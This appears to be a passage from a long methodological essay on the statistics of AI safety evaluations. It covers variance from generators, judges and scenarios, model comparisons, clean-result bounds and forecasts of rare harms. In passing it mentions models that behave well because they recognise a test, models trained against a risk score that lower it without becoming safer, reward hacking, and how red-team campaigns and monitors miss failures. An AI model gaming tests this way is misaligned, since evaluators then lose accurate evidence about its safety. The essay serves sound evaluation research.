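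A pilot study with this design, called a G-study in generalizability theory, estimates each variance component. A D-study then uses those estimates to determine how many generators, scenarios, rollouts and judges the real test needs.

### Estimating the components

Suppose the team runs a pilot in which five generators each write 100 scenarios from the same configuration. The target plays each scenario once and fails 1%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 11% of them, depending on the generator. The average is 6%, and the variance of the five scores is

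(5² + 2² + 0² + 2² + 5²)/4 = 14.5 squared percentage points.

The scores would vary somewhat even if the generators wrote equally hard scenarios, because each wrote only 100. The variance of a single rollout is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, or 564 squared points, so an average of 100 has a variance of about 5.6. Subtracting that from 14.5 leaves about 9 for differences between the generators, or a standard deviation of 3 points.

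To divide the variance of 564 squared points among its sources, the team runs every scenario a second time. If scenario *i* has failure probability *pᵢ*, its two runs disagree with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), so half the share of scenarios whose runs disagree estimates the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). If 6.3% disagree, the rollout and the judge together contribute about 0.0314, or 314 squared points. The remaining 250 comes from differences between scenarios. Having the judge grade some transcripts twice would separate the judge's random error from the target's.

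Five generators give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between generators. The true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 11 points, by the same bell-curve calculation used earlier for repeated suites. A team that can't run a bigger pilot should repeat the next calculation with a larger generator variance to see whether its decision would change.

### Choosing the numbers

With *G* generators, *n* scenarios from each and *k* rollouts of each scenario, the variance of the overall score is

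9/*G* + 250/(*Gn*) + 314/(*Gnk*).

| Design | Total rollouts | Variance (squared points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generator, 100 scenarios, 1 rollout each | 100 | 14.6 | 3.8 points |
| 1 generator, 1,000 scenarios, 1 rollout each | 1,000 | 9.6 | 3.1 points |
| 1 generator, 100 scenarios, 10 rollouts each | 1,000 | 11.8 | 3.4 points |
| 4 generators, 100 scenarios each, 1 rollout each | 400 | 3.7 | 1.9 points |
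| 4 generators, 25 scenarios each, 1 rollout each | 100 | 7.9 | 2.8 points |

The standard error of the team's original test is 2.4 points if the result is meant to apply only to the one generator it used, and 3.8 if it is meant to apply to others. Ten times as many scenarios from that generator would lower the 3.8 only to 3.1, and no number of them could bring it below 3. Splitting the original 100 scenarios among four generators gives a smaller standard error than either of the 1,000-rollout designs, with a tenth as many rollouts.

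With four generators and 100 scenarios from each, a score of 6% would have an approximate 95% interval of 2.3% to 9.7%, with the upper end just below the developer's limit. This assumes that the generator variance of 9 is known. If the team had to estimate it from those four scores alone, the interval would extend 3.18 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, and its upper end would be about 12%.

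The formula also assumes that the generators resemble a random sample of the models an evaluator might reasonably use. Four models from one company would probably write more similar scenarios than four from different companies. A gap shared by all the generators, like the missing cultural questions in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, adds nothing to the measured variance. Because every design in the table uses one judge, the team still has to correct for that judge's systematic errors.

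### One frozen suite or everything a generator could write

The same 6% can support claims of different breadth, and each has its own standard error:

| The claim covers | Sources of error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 scenarios | Rollout and judge | 1.8 points |
| All scenarios this generator would write | Rollout, judge and scenario | 2.4 points |
| Scenarios from comparable generators | Rollout, judge, scenario and generator | 3.8 points |

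In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for this choice, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three capability benchmarks.

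The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √*n*, is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from the choice of questions, which are fixed in that case. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both findings can be right, because one model did better on those questions but there is too little evidence that it would do better on similar ones.

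For a Bloom configuration, the similar questions are the other items the same generator would write from that configuration. A frozen suite is a sample of those items, so it can support the broader claim if the standard error includes the variation between scenarios. But if the suite has leaked into the target's training data, it can support only the narrow claim.

Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models. Like the item response model described earlier, these assign each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and they treat the difficulties as random draws from a population. The method requires more assumptions than simple averaging, but it gave narrower intervals in NIST's data. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. In one comparison, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning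 tasks. The models answered each question more consistently on the table-reading task, but its questions varied more in difficulty. On the task of judging logical arguments, the questions were closer in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions to the first task and from rerunning questions on the second.

### Scenarios that come in families

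All of this assumes that a generator's scenarios are independent draws. If a suite of 100 has 20 base scenarios with four variants each, as Bloom would produce at a diversity setting of 0.2, a target that fails one scenario will probably fail others that share its base.

Suppose each item has variance *σ*² and any two items in the same family have correlation *ρ*. The total for a family of *m* items has variance *mσ*² from the items themselves and *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² from the pairs. The average over all *n* items therefore has variance

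(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. With families of five and a correlation of 0.3, it is 2.2, so the 100 scenarios provide as much information as 45 independent ones.

Evaluators can calculate a clustered standard error from the results without knowing *ρ*. They subtract the overall average from each item's result, sum the differences within each family, square each family's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by *n*. If the six failures in the team's suite came from six different families of five, the clustered standard error would be 2.0 points. If five of them came from one family, it would be 4.9. The score is 6% either way, but in the second case one weakness shows up in all five variants of a family, and another suite might contain two such families or none.

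This estimate is unreliable when there are few families, or when few families contain a failure. An alternative is to resample the results many times and measure how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

Reruns of a scenario also form a family. In the team's example, two rollouts of the same scenario have a correlation of 250/564, or 0.44. Ten rollouts of each of 100 scenarios then have a design effect of 5, so the 1,000 rollouts give about as much information as 200 independent ones. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.75 points for this generator's scenarios, instead of the correct 1.7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such cases. *evalci* (2026),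 which describes a software library for applying them, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that assume independence.

### What more scenarios can't fix

All the scenarios from one generator also form a family. In the example, the correlation between two scenarios from the same generator is 9/573, or 0.016, but the design effect is still about 2.6 with 100 scenarios and nearly 17 with 1,000. If a generator's habit slightly affects every scenario, writing more scenarios doesn't average it out. A single suite isn't enough to detect the problem, because a clustered standard error requires several clusters.

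A larger suite can make the published interval more misleading. If the team ignores variation between generators and calculates a 95% interval from the rollouts alone, an interval based on 100 scenarios will contain the average rate across generators about 78% of the time. With 1,000 scenarios, the interval is much narrower and will contain that rate only 37% of the time.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in simulations where the neglected factors were the judge and the wording of its instructions. He then measured these factors on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges scored 141 responses that four models had given to 36 prompts. Differences between the judges' averages made up 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements about particular responses another 16.7%.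 In this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

Messing used these estimates to compare designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the three judges would reduce the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A variance estimated from three judges is rough, although the judges still accounted for 68% to 83% of the total variance when Messing left out any one of them. The larger errors apply only to claims about judges in general, so Messing's intervals are too wide for results reported for a named panel.

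Evaluators can use several judges without paying for more judging. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, have a panel take turns, so that each of five judges scores a fifth of the answers. Their formula shows why this works. For *n* scenarios, *m* answers to each, and *K* judges chosen from a panel of *P*, the variance of a model's score is

*σ*²(scenario)/*n* + *σ*²(answer)/(*nm*) + *σ*²(residual)/(*nmK*) + [*σ*²(judge)/*K*] × (*P* − *K*)/(*P* − 1).

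Adding scenarios shrinks every term except the last. That term reaches zero when all the judges on the panel take part equally, because the strict judges then offset the lenient ones. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, a single judge contributed 0.339 of a total variance of 0.355.

Zhu and colleagues compared rankings of five models, using five judgments per question. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulated tests with a single judge and in 20% with judges taking turns. The panel's top two models were only 0.03 points apart on a 10-point scale, so many of these changes would hardly matter. On a mental-health test with wider gaps, the figures were 20% with a single judge and zero with judges taking turns.

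Having the five judges take turns corrects for differences in strictness among them, but not for any leniency they all share. An evaluator also can't measure a judge's strictness once and use that to correct its scores on every test, because strictness can change from test to test. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on the mental-health test.

The same limit applies when the aim is to tell models apart. In September 2026, Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each). A judge that is strict with everyone doesn't affect the ranking, but a judge that is unusually kind to one system does. If *σ*²(system) is the variance between systems and *σ*²(system × judge) measures this favouritism, the highest reliability that one judge can reach, even with unlimited items, is

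*σ*²(system)/[*σ*²(system) + *σ*²(system × judge)].

On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 when Anand counted nine judges and 0.80 when he counted only the six current ones, so it depends heavily on which judges an evaluator might have used. Going from 30 to 80 questions lowered the smallest statistically significant difference from 0.63 to 0.54 points on a 5-point scale. It would have fallen to 0.39 if all the error had come from the questions.

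All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand collected from published papers were smaller than this. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the papers, because the 42 systems come from very different models. The same judges may favour both a model and its improved version, so more of the favouritism would cancel when the two are compared.

The ceiling nearly disappeared, at 0.986, when judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. For safety tests, picking the better answer also doesn't settle the main question of whether a model is within the 10% limit, since both models could be above it.

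Caching can make a variance estimate too low. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially identical to the originals because a server was returning stored copies of earlier replies. An evaluator who didn't notice would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### How much of a score comes from the target

*When No Benchmark Exists*, published in May 2026, applies this kind of analysis to a safety auditor. Its tool, SimpleAudit, scores a model from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen model, each in its ordinary form and in a version with its refusals removed, and varied the auditor and the judge. For each factor they report a partial *η*², which is

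(variation due to the factor)/(variation due to the factor + unexplained variation).

*When No Benchmark Exists* gives 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These aren't shares of the total, and they add up to 1.05. Converted to shares, they come to roughly 38%, 14% and 12%, with 36% unexplained. (The conversion is approximate because the researchers did not test every combination of models.)

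The target's share is large partly because half the targets were altered to be unsafe. Among the ordinary models alone, which is closer to the choice a customer would face, the same conversion gives a share of about 50% for the target and 41% for the auditor and judge together.

The analysis has no interaction terms, so an auditor that is harder on one target than on another adds to the unexplained variance. Other results suggest that this happens. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the ordinary models scored almost the same. The researchers therefore recommend an auditor whose abilities suit the models under test. But if several auditors are suitable, the ranking may depend on which one the evaluator picks.

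All these runs used the same eight scenarios, because measuring the variation between sets of scenarios would have cost too much. The figures therefore can't show how the score would change with a different set of eight.

The researchers also conclude that ten runs are enough for a stable score. For ordinary models, the typical gap between a scenario's score from a few runs and its score from all ten fell from 8.3 points for one run to 0.9 for nine. But the nine runs are among the ten they are compared with, so the gap would shrink this much for any independent runs. The expected gap at nine runs is a ninth of the gap at one, and 8.3/9 is about 0.9. By the same arithmetic, a scenario's ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points from its true average. An average over all the scenarios would be steadier.

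The researchers ran the same checks on Petri, using the same scenarios. Its score for concerning behaviour almost perfectly separated the ordinary models from the altered ones, and depended more on the target than on the auditor or judge. For "admirable" behaviour, the judge's partial *η*² was 0.26 and the target's 0.20, too close to tell which matters more. The score for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended mostly on the target, but it separated ordinary from altered models poorly or not at all at the two larger sizes. Of Petri's 38 dimensions, 13 never registered anything. Anyone comparing models on a Petri dimension should therefore choose it before seeing the scores and check it before making the comparison.

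### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the variance of the difference is

Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*).

When the models tend to fail the same scenarios, their scores have positive covariance, which makes the estimated difference between the scores more precise. A frozen suite lets the evaluator gain this precision by comparing the models scenario by scenario.

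Suppose model A fails 30 of 100 scenarios and model B fails 20. If each model had its own suite, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be 6.1 points, and the difference would not be statistically significant. If both models ran the same suite, they might both fail 18 scenarios, with A alone failing 12 and B alone failing two. Only the 14 scenarios where the results differ help show which model is better. The standard error falls to 3.6 points, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time if the models were equally likely to fail. Separate suites would need almost three times as many scenarios to be as precise.

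The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated, so Miller recommends publishing that correlation along with the difference and its standard error. The correlation may be weaker in multi-turn tests, because the auditor improvises and the same scenario can lead to two different conversations. When attacks adapt to each target, the evaluator can pair the results only by the original request.

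Pairing also removes the effect of the generator's average difficulty, but not its tendency to suit one model better than the other. Suppose the true gap between A and B varies across generators with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error for a claim about generators in general is then √(3.6² + 4²), or 5.4 points, and the 10-point gap is no longer statistically significant. Splitting the 100 scenarios among four generators would reduce the standard error to 4.1 points, making a 10-point gap significant again.

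In *When No Benchmark Exists*, the gap between two models depended heavily on the subject of the scenarios. On 36 Norwegian scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter Borealis model scored 6.0 points higher than Google's Gemma 3 of the same size. The spread over ten runs gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 11 points, which covers only the noise from rerunning those scenarios. The gap was 8.2 points on healthcare and public-sector scenarios but 1.6 on scenarios about language, where Borealis also had more critical failures.

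### New scenarios for each model

An evaluator worried about leaks can write a fresh suite, freeze it until all the models have been run, and then retire it. This is better than giving each model new scenarios, because then the scenario noise in the two scores adds up instead of partly cancelling, and the standard error in the example goes back to 6.1 points.

That doesn't work if the older model is no longer available. The comparison then depends almost entirely on the anchor scenarios described earlier, because one suite may be harder than the other by an unknown amount. With 40 anchors, each run ten times per model, the standard error stays at about 3 points even if each suite also has 1,000 new scenarios.

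The new scenarios become useful again if the results of reference models tested on both suites give the evaluator good reason to think the suites are equally hard for the two models being compared.

### Comparing many models

Bloom's main results cover 16 models, which makes 120 pairs for each behaviour. If all 16 had the same true rate, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about six false differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 120 pairs, a difference has to be about 3.5 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 2. An evaluator who names one pair in advance and tests only that pair doesn't need the correction.

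Li and Ni calculate intervals for all pairs of models together, so that the chance of making any false claim on a benchmark stays near 5%. They also keep the results for different settings separate. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons, and averaging would have produced a single winner in 15 of them. They declare a winner only if the same model is clearly ahead in every setting. Safety evaluators can apply the same rule to item generators by publishing the gap between models for each generator before averaging.

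Comparing a model with itself is also useful, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends a null test for this. The evaluator runs the same model twice under two labels and analyses the results as if they came from different models. If the analysis finds a difference much more than 5% of the time, the standard errors are too small. Li and Ni's version split the prompt wordings into two halves. The method that averaged over settings produced a false winner 18.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for Li and Ni's own method.

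### Are rankings safer than scores?

Evaluators often concede that a score's absolute level is arbitrary but say that it can still rank models. Gupta and colleagues tested this for self-preferential bias in four Claude models. They varied one Bloom setting at a time and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, using Kendall's *W*. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For random rankings it averages 1 divided by the number of rankings, which here is 0.20 or 0.25. *W* also implies an average correlation between any two of the rankings, which is easier to interpret:

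| Setting that varied | Values | Kendall's *W* | *p*-value | Average correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Maximum number of turns | 1, 2, 5 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | Four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.2 |

The *p*-value is the probability of agreement at least this strong if the rankings were random. Only the first *p*-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but real agreement can be hard to detect with four models and four or five rankings.

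Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to the number of examples and turns. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model in nearly every configuration, and that alone could explain the agreement. If one of four models always ranks last and the other three are in random order, *W* averages about 0.7. The values of 0.66 and 0.63 are therefore no evidence that the order of the other three models was stable.

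Across reasoning-effort settings, *W* was 0.38. It would have been at least 0.6 if Sonnet 4.5 had come last in every ranking, so Sonnet 4.5 must have lost or shared last place at least once. Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably sampling noise, which more rollouts would reduce. The rest would remain, because a change of setting can affect some models more than others. In Slater and colleagues' study, for instance, the two targets swapped places on reward hacking when the Grok 4.5 auditor received a codebase, although the gaps were small.

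These experiments support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was less biased than the other three models under most settings, but they don't give a customer grounds for choosing between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Evaluators who publish rankings can make this clear by giving models the same rank when their order changes between reasonable settings.

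## What a clean result shows about rare harms

Suppose the developer retrains the model that failed six scenarios, the team tests the new version on 300 new scenarios, and the judge finds no failures. That result easily meets a 10% limit. For a severe harm, though, the developer might want a failure rate below one in 10,000, and 300 clean scenarios can't establish that.

### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is *p*, the model passes all *n* independent scenarios with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

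(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 300 scenarios produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of runs of that size would contain at least one failure. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 scenarios with no failures.

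Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. A surgeon with 60 operations and no complications can rule out only complication rates above about 5%.

The bound is not an estimate of the rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious figure in later calculations can mislead. Suppose one model has passed 300 scenarios and another has passed 3,000. Using the bounds as their failure rates would make the first look ten times as dangerous, although the only known difference is the amount of testing. The paper recommends starting from a probability distribution that reflects existing knowledge about the rate, then updating it with the test results. The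 choice of distribution matters, because two standard ones meant to express ignorance give average rates of 0.33% and 0.17% after 300 clean trials.

A run can also look clean because the judge missed failures. If a judge catches only 80% of them, it flags a scenario with probability 0.8*p*, and the bound after 300 clean scenarios rises from 1% to 1.25%. When a medical trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* likewise points out that no diagnostic test is perfect, so even testing every animal could not prove a herd free of infection.

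### When the scenarios resemble one another

Suppose the 300 scenarios form 50 families of six, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. By the design-effect formula, the 300 scenarios are equivalent to 300/3.5, or about 86, independent trials, and the bound rises to about 3.5%.

This correction is approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure probability drawn from a Beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that a family of six is clean is

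(1 − *p*)(1 − *p*/2)(1 − *p*/3)(1 − *p*/4)(1 − *p*/5)(1 − *p*/6).

Raising this to the 50th power and setting it equal to 0.05 gives a bound of 2.4%. The design effect gives a higher bound because it treats failures as if they came in groups of about 3.5, which is close to the worst pattern that a correlation of 0.5 allows.

| Results within a family | Upper bound after 300 clean scenarios |
|---|---|
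| Independent | 1.0% |
| Correlation of 0.5, beta-binomial model | 2.4% |
| Correlation of 0.5, design effect | 3.5% |
| Always identical | 5.8% |

The team can't tell from a clean run which of these rows applies, because estimating the correlation requires failures, to see whether they cluster in the same families. It could use the correlation estimated from another model that fails some of these scenarios, but the new model's failures might cluster differently. The safest option is to count families instead of scenarios and report a bound of 5.8%. Even this bound assumes that the families are independent, and it covers only the kinds of scenario that this generator writes.

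### How far a clean result should shift an opinion

The rule of three gives a range of rates that the test can't rule out. In July 2026, Kaur asked how strongly a clean result should move someone from believing a model is risky to believing it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of a clean result if the model is risky, divided by the probability of a clean result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the model is risky before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

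Kaur compares a risky failure rate *p* with half that rate, because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. For *n* clean trials, the ratio is

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]*ⁿ*.

If the risky rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, each clean trial multiplies the odds that the model is risky by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The odds halve after 138 clean trials and fall to a tenth after 458. The team's 300 clean scenarios would divide the odds by about 4.5, lowering an initial 50% probability that the model is risky to 18%.

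The formula gives these sample sizes for other rates:

| Risky rate, compared with half that rate | Trials to divide the odds by 2 | By 10 | By 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Which column applies depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a risky model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is initially as likely to be risky as acceptable, the evaluator needs enough evidence to cut the odds that it is risky by a factor of 100.

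Whether a single failure counts against a model depends on which failure rates are being compared. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 trials is evidence for the lower rate, since the higher one would produce about five. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, one failure in 520 trials raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, while a clean run divides them by only 1.3.

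Kaur also calculates a rate below which no affordable test would help much. If 100,000 trials is the most anyone can run, a clean result can't halve the odds when the risky rate is below about

ln 2/(0.5 × 100,000) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵,

or one in 72,000. Kaur calls clean results below this boundary uninformative, but they still carry some evidence. At a rate of one in 100,000, for example, 100,000 clean trials would divide the odds by about 1.6. The boundary also depends on the comparison with half the rate. It would be half as high if the alternative were a model that never fails.

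All these figures assume nearly independent trials. Kaur counts AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, as large enough for a clean result to divide the odds by ten at a 1% rate, which takes 458 independent requests. But if the requests came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be worth only about 274 independent ones.

### What a failed attack is worth

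In adaptive red teaming, the chance of finding a failure depends on the attacker as well as the model. Kaur therefore replaces the two failure rates with two success rates for the whole attack procedure: *q*₁ against a risky model and *q*₀ against an acceptable one. If *n* independent campaigns all fail to elicit the harm, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]*ⁿ*.

Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the harm rates were 0.1% for risky models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure provides no evidence. A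 high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that an attack distinguishes risky models from acceptable ones well.

Here a trial is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run another, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first attempt. Even then, if the campaigns all use the same tactics, they may all miss the same weakness, and the formula will overstate what their failures show.

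To estimate *q*₁, evaluators need models that they know have the problem. Kaur calls these models positive controls and observes that laboratories often build them but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires acceptable models, and someone has to establish that they are acceptable.

### Bloom's altered models as a control

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on positive controls, which were models each given one of ten habits. They generated 50 rollouts for each altered model and 50 for its ordinary version, repeated this three times, and hid the system prompt from the models that played the user and judged the results. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten habits, with or without example transcripts in the configuration.

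The exception, self-promotion, shows why the control model needs checking too. The ordinary model already promoted itself, which made it a poor control, so Bloom may have measured both versions correctly.

These results make a low Bloom score for one of the nine habits more credible, but they don't show that Bloom would catch a rare harm. A system prompt that tells a model to flatter people applies in every conversation. If a habit appeared in only one conversation in 1,000, a set of 50 rollouts would contain no example of it 95% of the time, and even a perfect judge would then have nothing to detect. A control closer to a rare harm would be a model altered to misbehave only in an unusual situation, such as when a user mentions a pending lawsuit.

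The choice of generator also matters. When GPT-5 played the user, it barely brought out the habit of increasing pep, so a clean result from that set-up would have been weak evidence that the habit was absent. The altered models had no instruction to hide their habits, so the detection rate measured on them will be too high for a target that behaves well because it recognises a test. Kaur makes the same point about positive controls in general.

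### Estimating rare failures with an unsafe model

A request that looks clean after a few responses may still fail in later ones. Broadwater and Broadwater sent 313 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B and found 277 with no failure in the first five responses. Within 25 responses, 21 of those 277 had failed. When the model had a basic safety prompt, only two of 309 initially clean requests failed.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

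Sampling on that scale is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used deliberately unsafe models as a shortcut. They changed a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled *k* replies from this version, and corrected for the change:

estimated rate = (1/*k*) Σ *hᵢ* × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*).

Here, *hᵢ* is 1 if the judge finds reply *xᵢ* harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the original model would write that reply, and *q*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies.

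They also found that ordinary rewording could greatly change the risk. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one generated item may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for the next.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test can also record how close each request came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict how dangerous the worst request would be in a much larger set:

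1. Estimate each request's probability *p* of eliciting the behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small observations. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) chance of eliciting the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and on a straight line it shrinks by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the worst request in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

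Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers.

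A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 0.1% could mean 1%. Still, the method can give a warning when every sampled reply was harmless, which a simple count of failures can't do. (Feng and colleagues forecast something different: the result of more attempts at the same set of requests. They caution that their fitted curve may change if the set does.)

### Why generated items can mislead a forecast

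The forecast assumes that the test contains the same kinds of request as real use, in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues had a model generate all their requests, then drew the small and large sets from the same collection. Their results show that a small set can forecast results on a larger set from the same generator, but real users may send requests that the generator would never write. Angell and colleagues' forecasting test had a similar limit. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so both parts mostly contained versions of the same requests.

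The method did worse on requests from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Real prompts may be more varied than the ones Jones and colleagues generated, although the two studies also measured different behaviours.

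Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons the forecast can be too low. The scores may curve upwards beyond the range of the test, so a straight-line forecast falls short. Or the test may lack a rare kind of request that is much more dangerous than the rest. In one of their experiments, attackers tried to extract a password from a model, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of these about 87% of the time, while a set of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time. The ordinary prompts gave little indication of how well the optimised ones would work.

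When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from the other families, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. A generator that avoids or refuses to write the most dangerous requests could cause the same problem. Near-copies could cause a different problem, because the ten highest scores might all come from one family, so the line fitted to them would describe only variations on a single scenario.

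Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst scores are easier to forecast. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. But training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure, because the model may learn to lower it without becoming safer. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

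OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method, announced in June, that previews a new model's behavior without using generated openings. OpenAI takes conversations from an earlier model's users, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the model misbehaves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports tests on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. After release, OpenAI can repeat the measurement on real traffic and compare it with the prediction.

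According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulating deployment from past conversations makes coverage largely a matter of running enough simulated conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour. By the rule of three, a million clean conversations would still leave an upper bound of about three in a million on the rate of misbehaviour, if the conversations were independent and the audit missed nothing. Past conversations also can't include uses that people discover only after the new model is released.

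## What a report must contain to support a deployment decision

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags. If Sol had 200 flags and Astra had 100, chance could hardly explain the difference. If Sol had 20 and Astra had 10, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time between two equally safe models.

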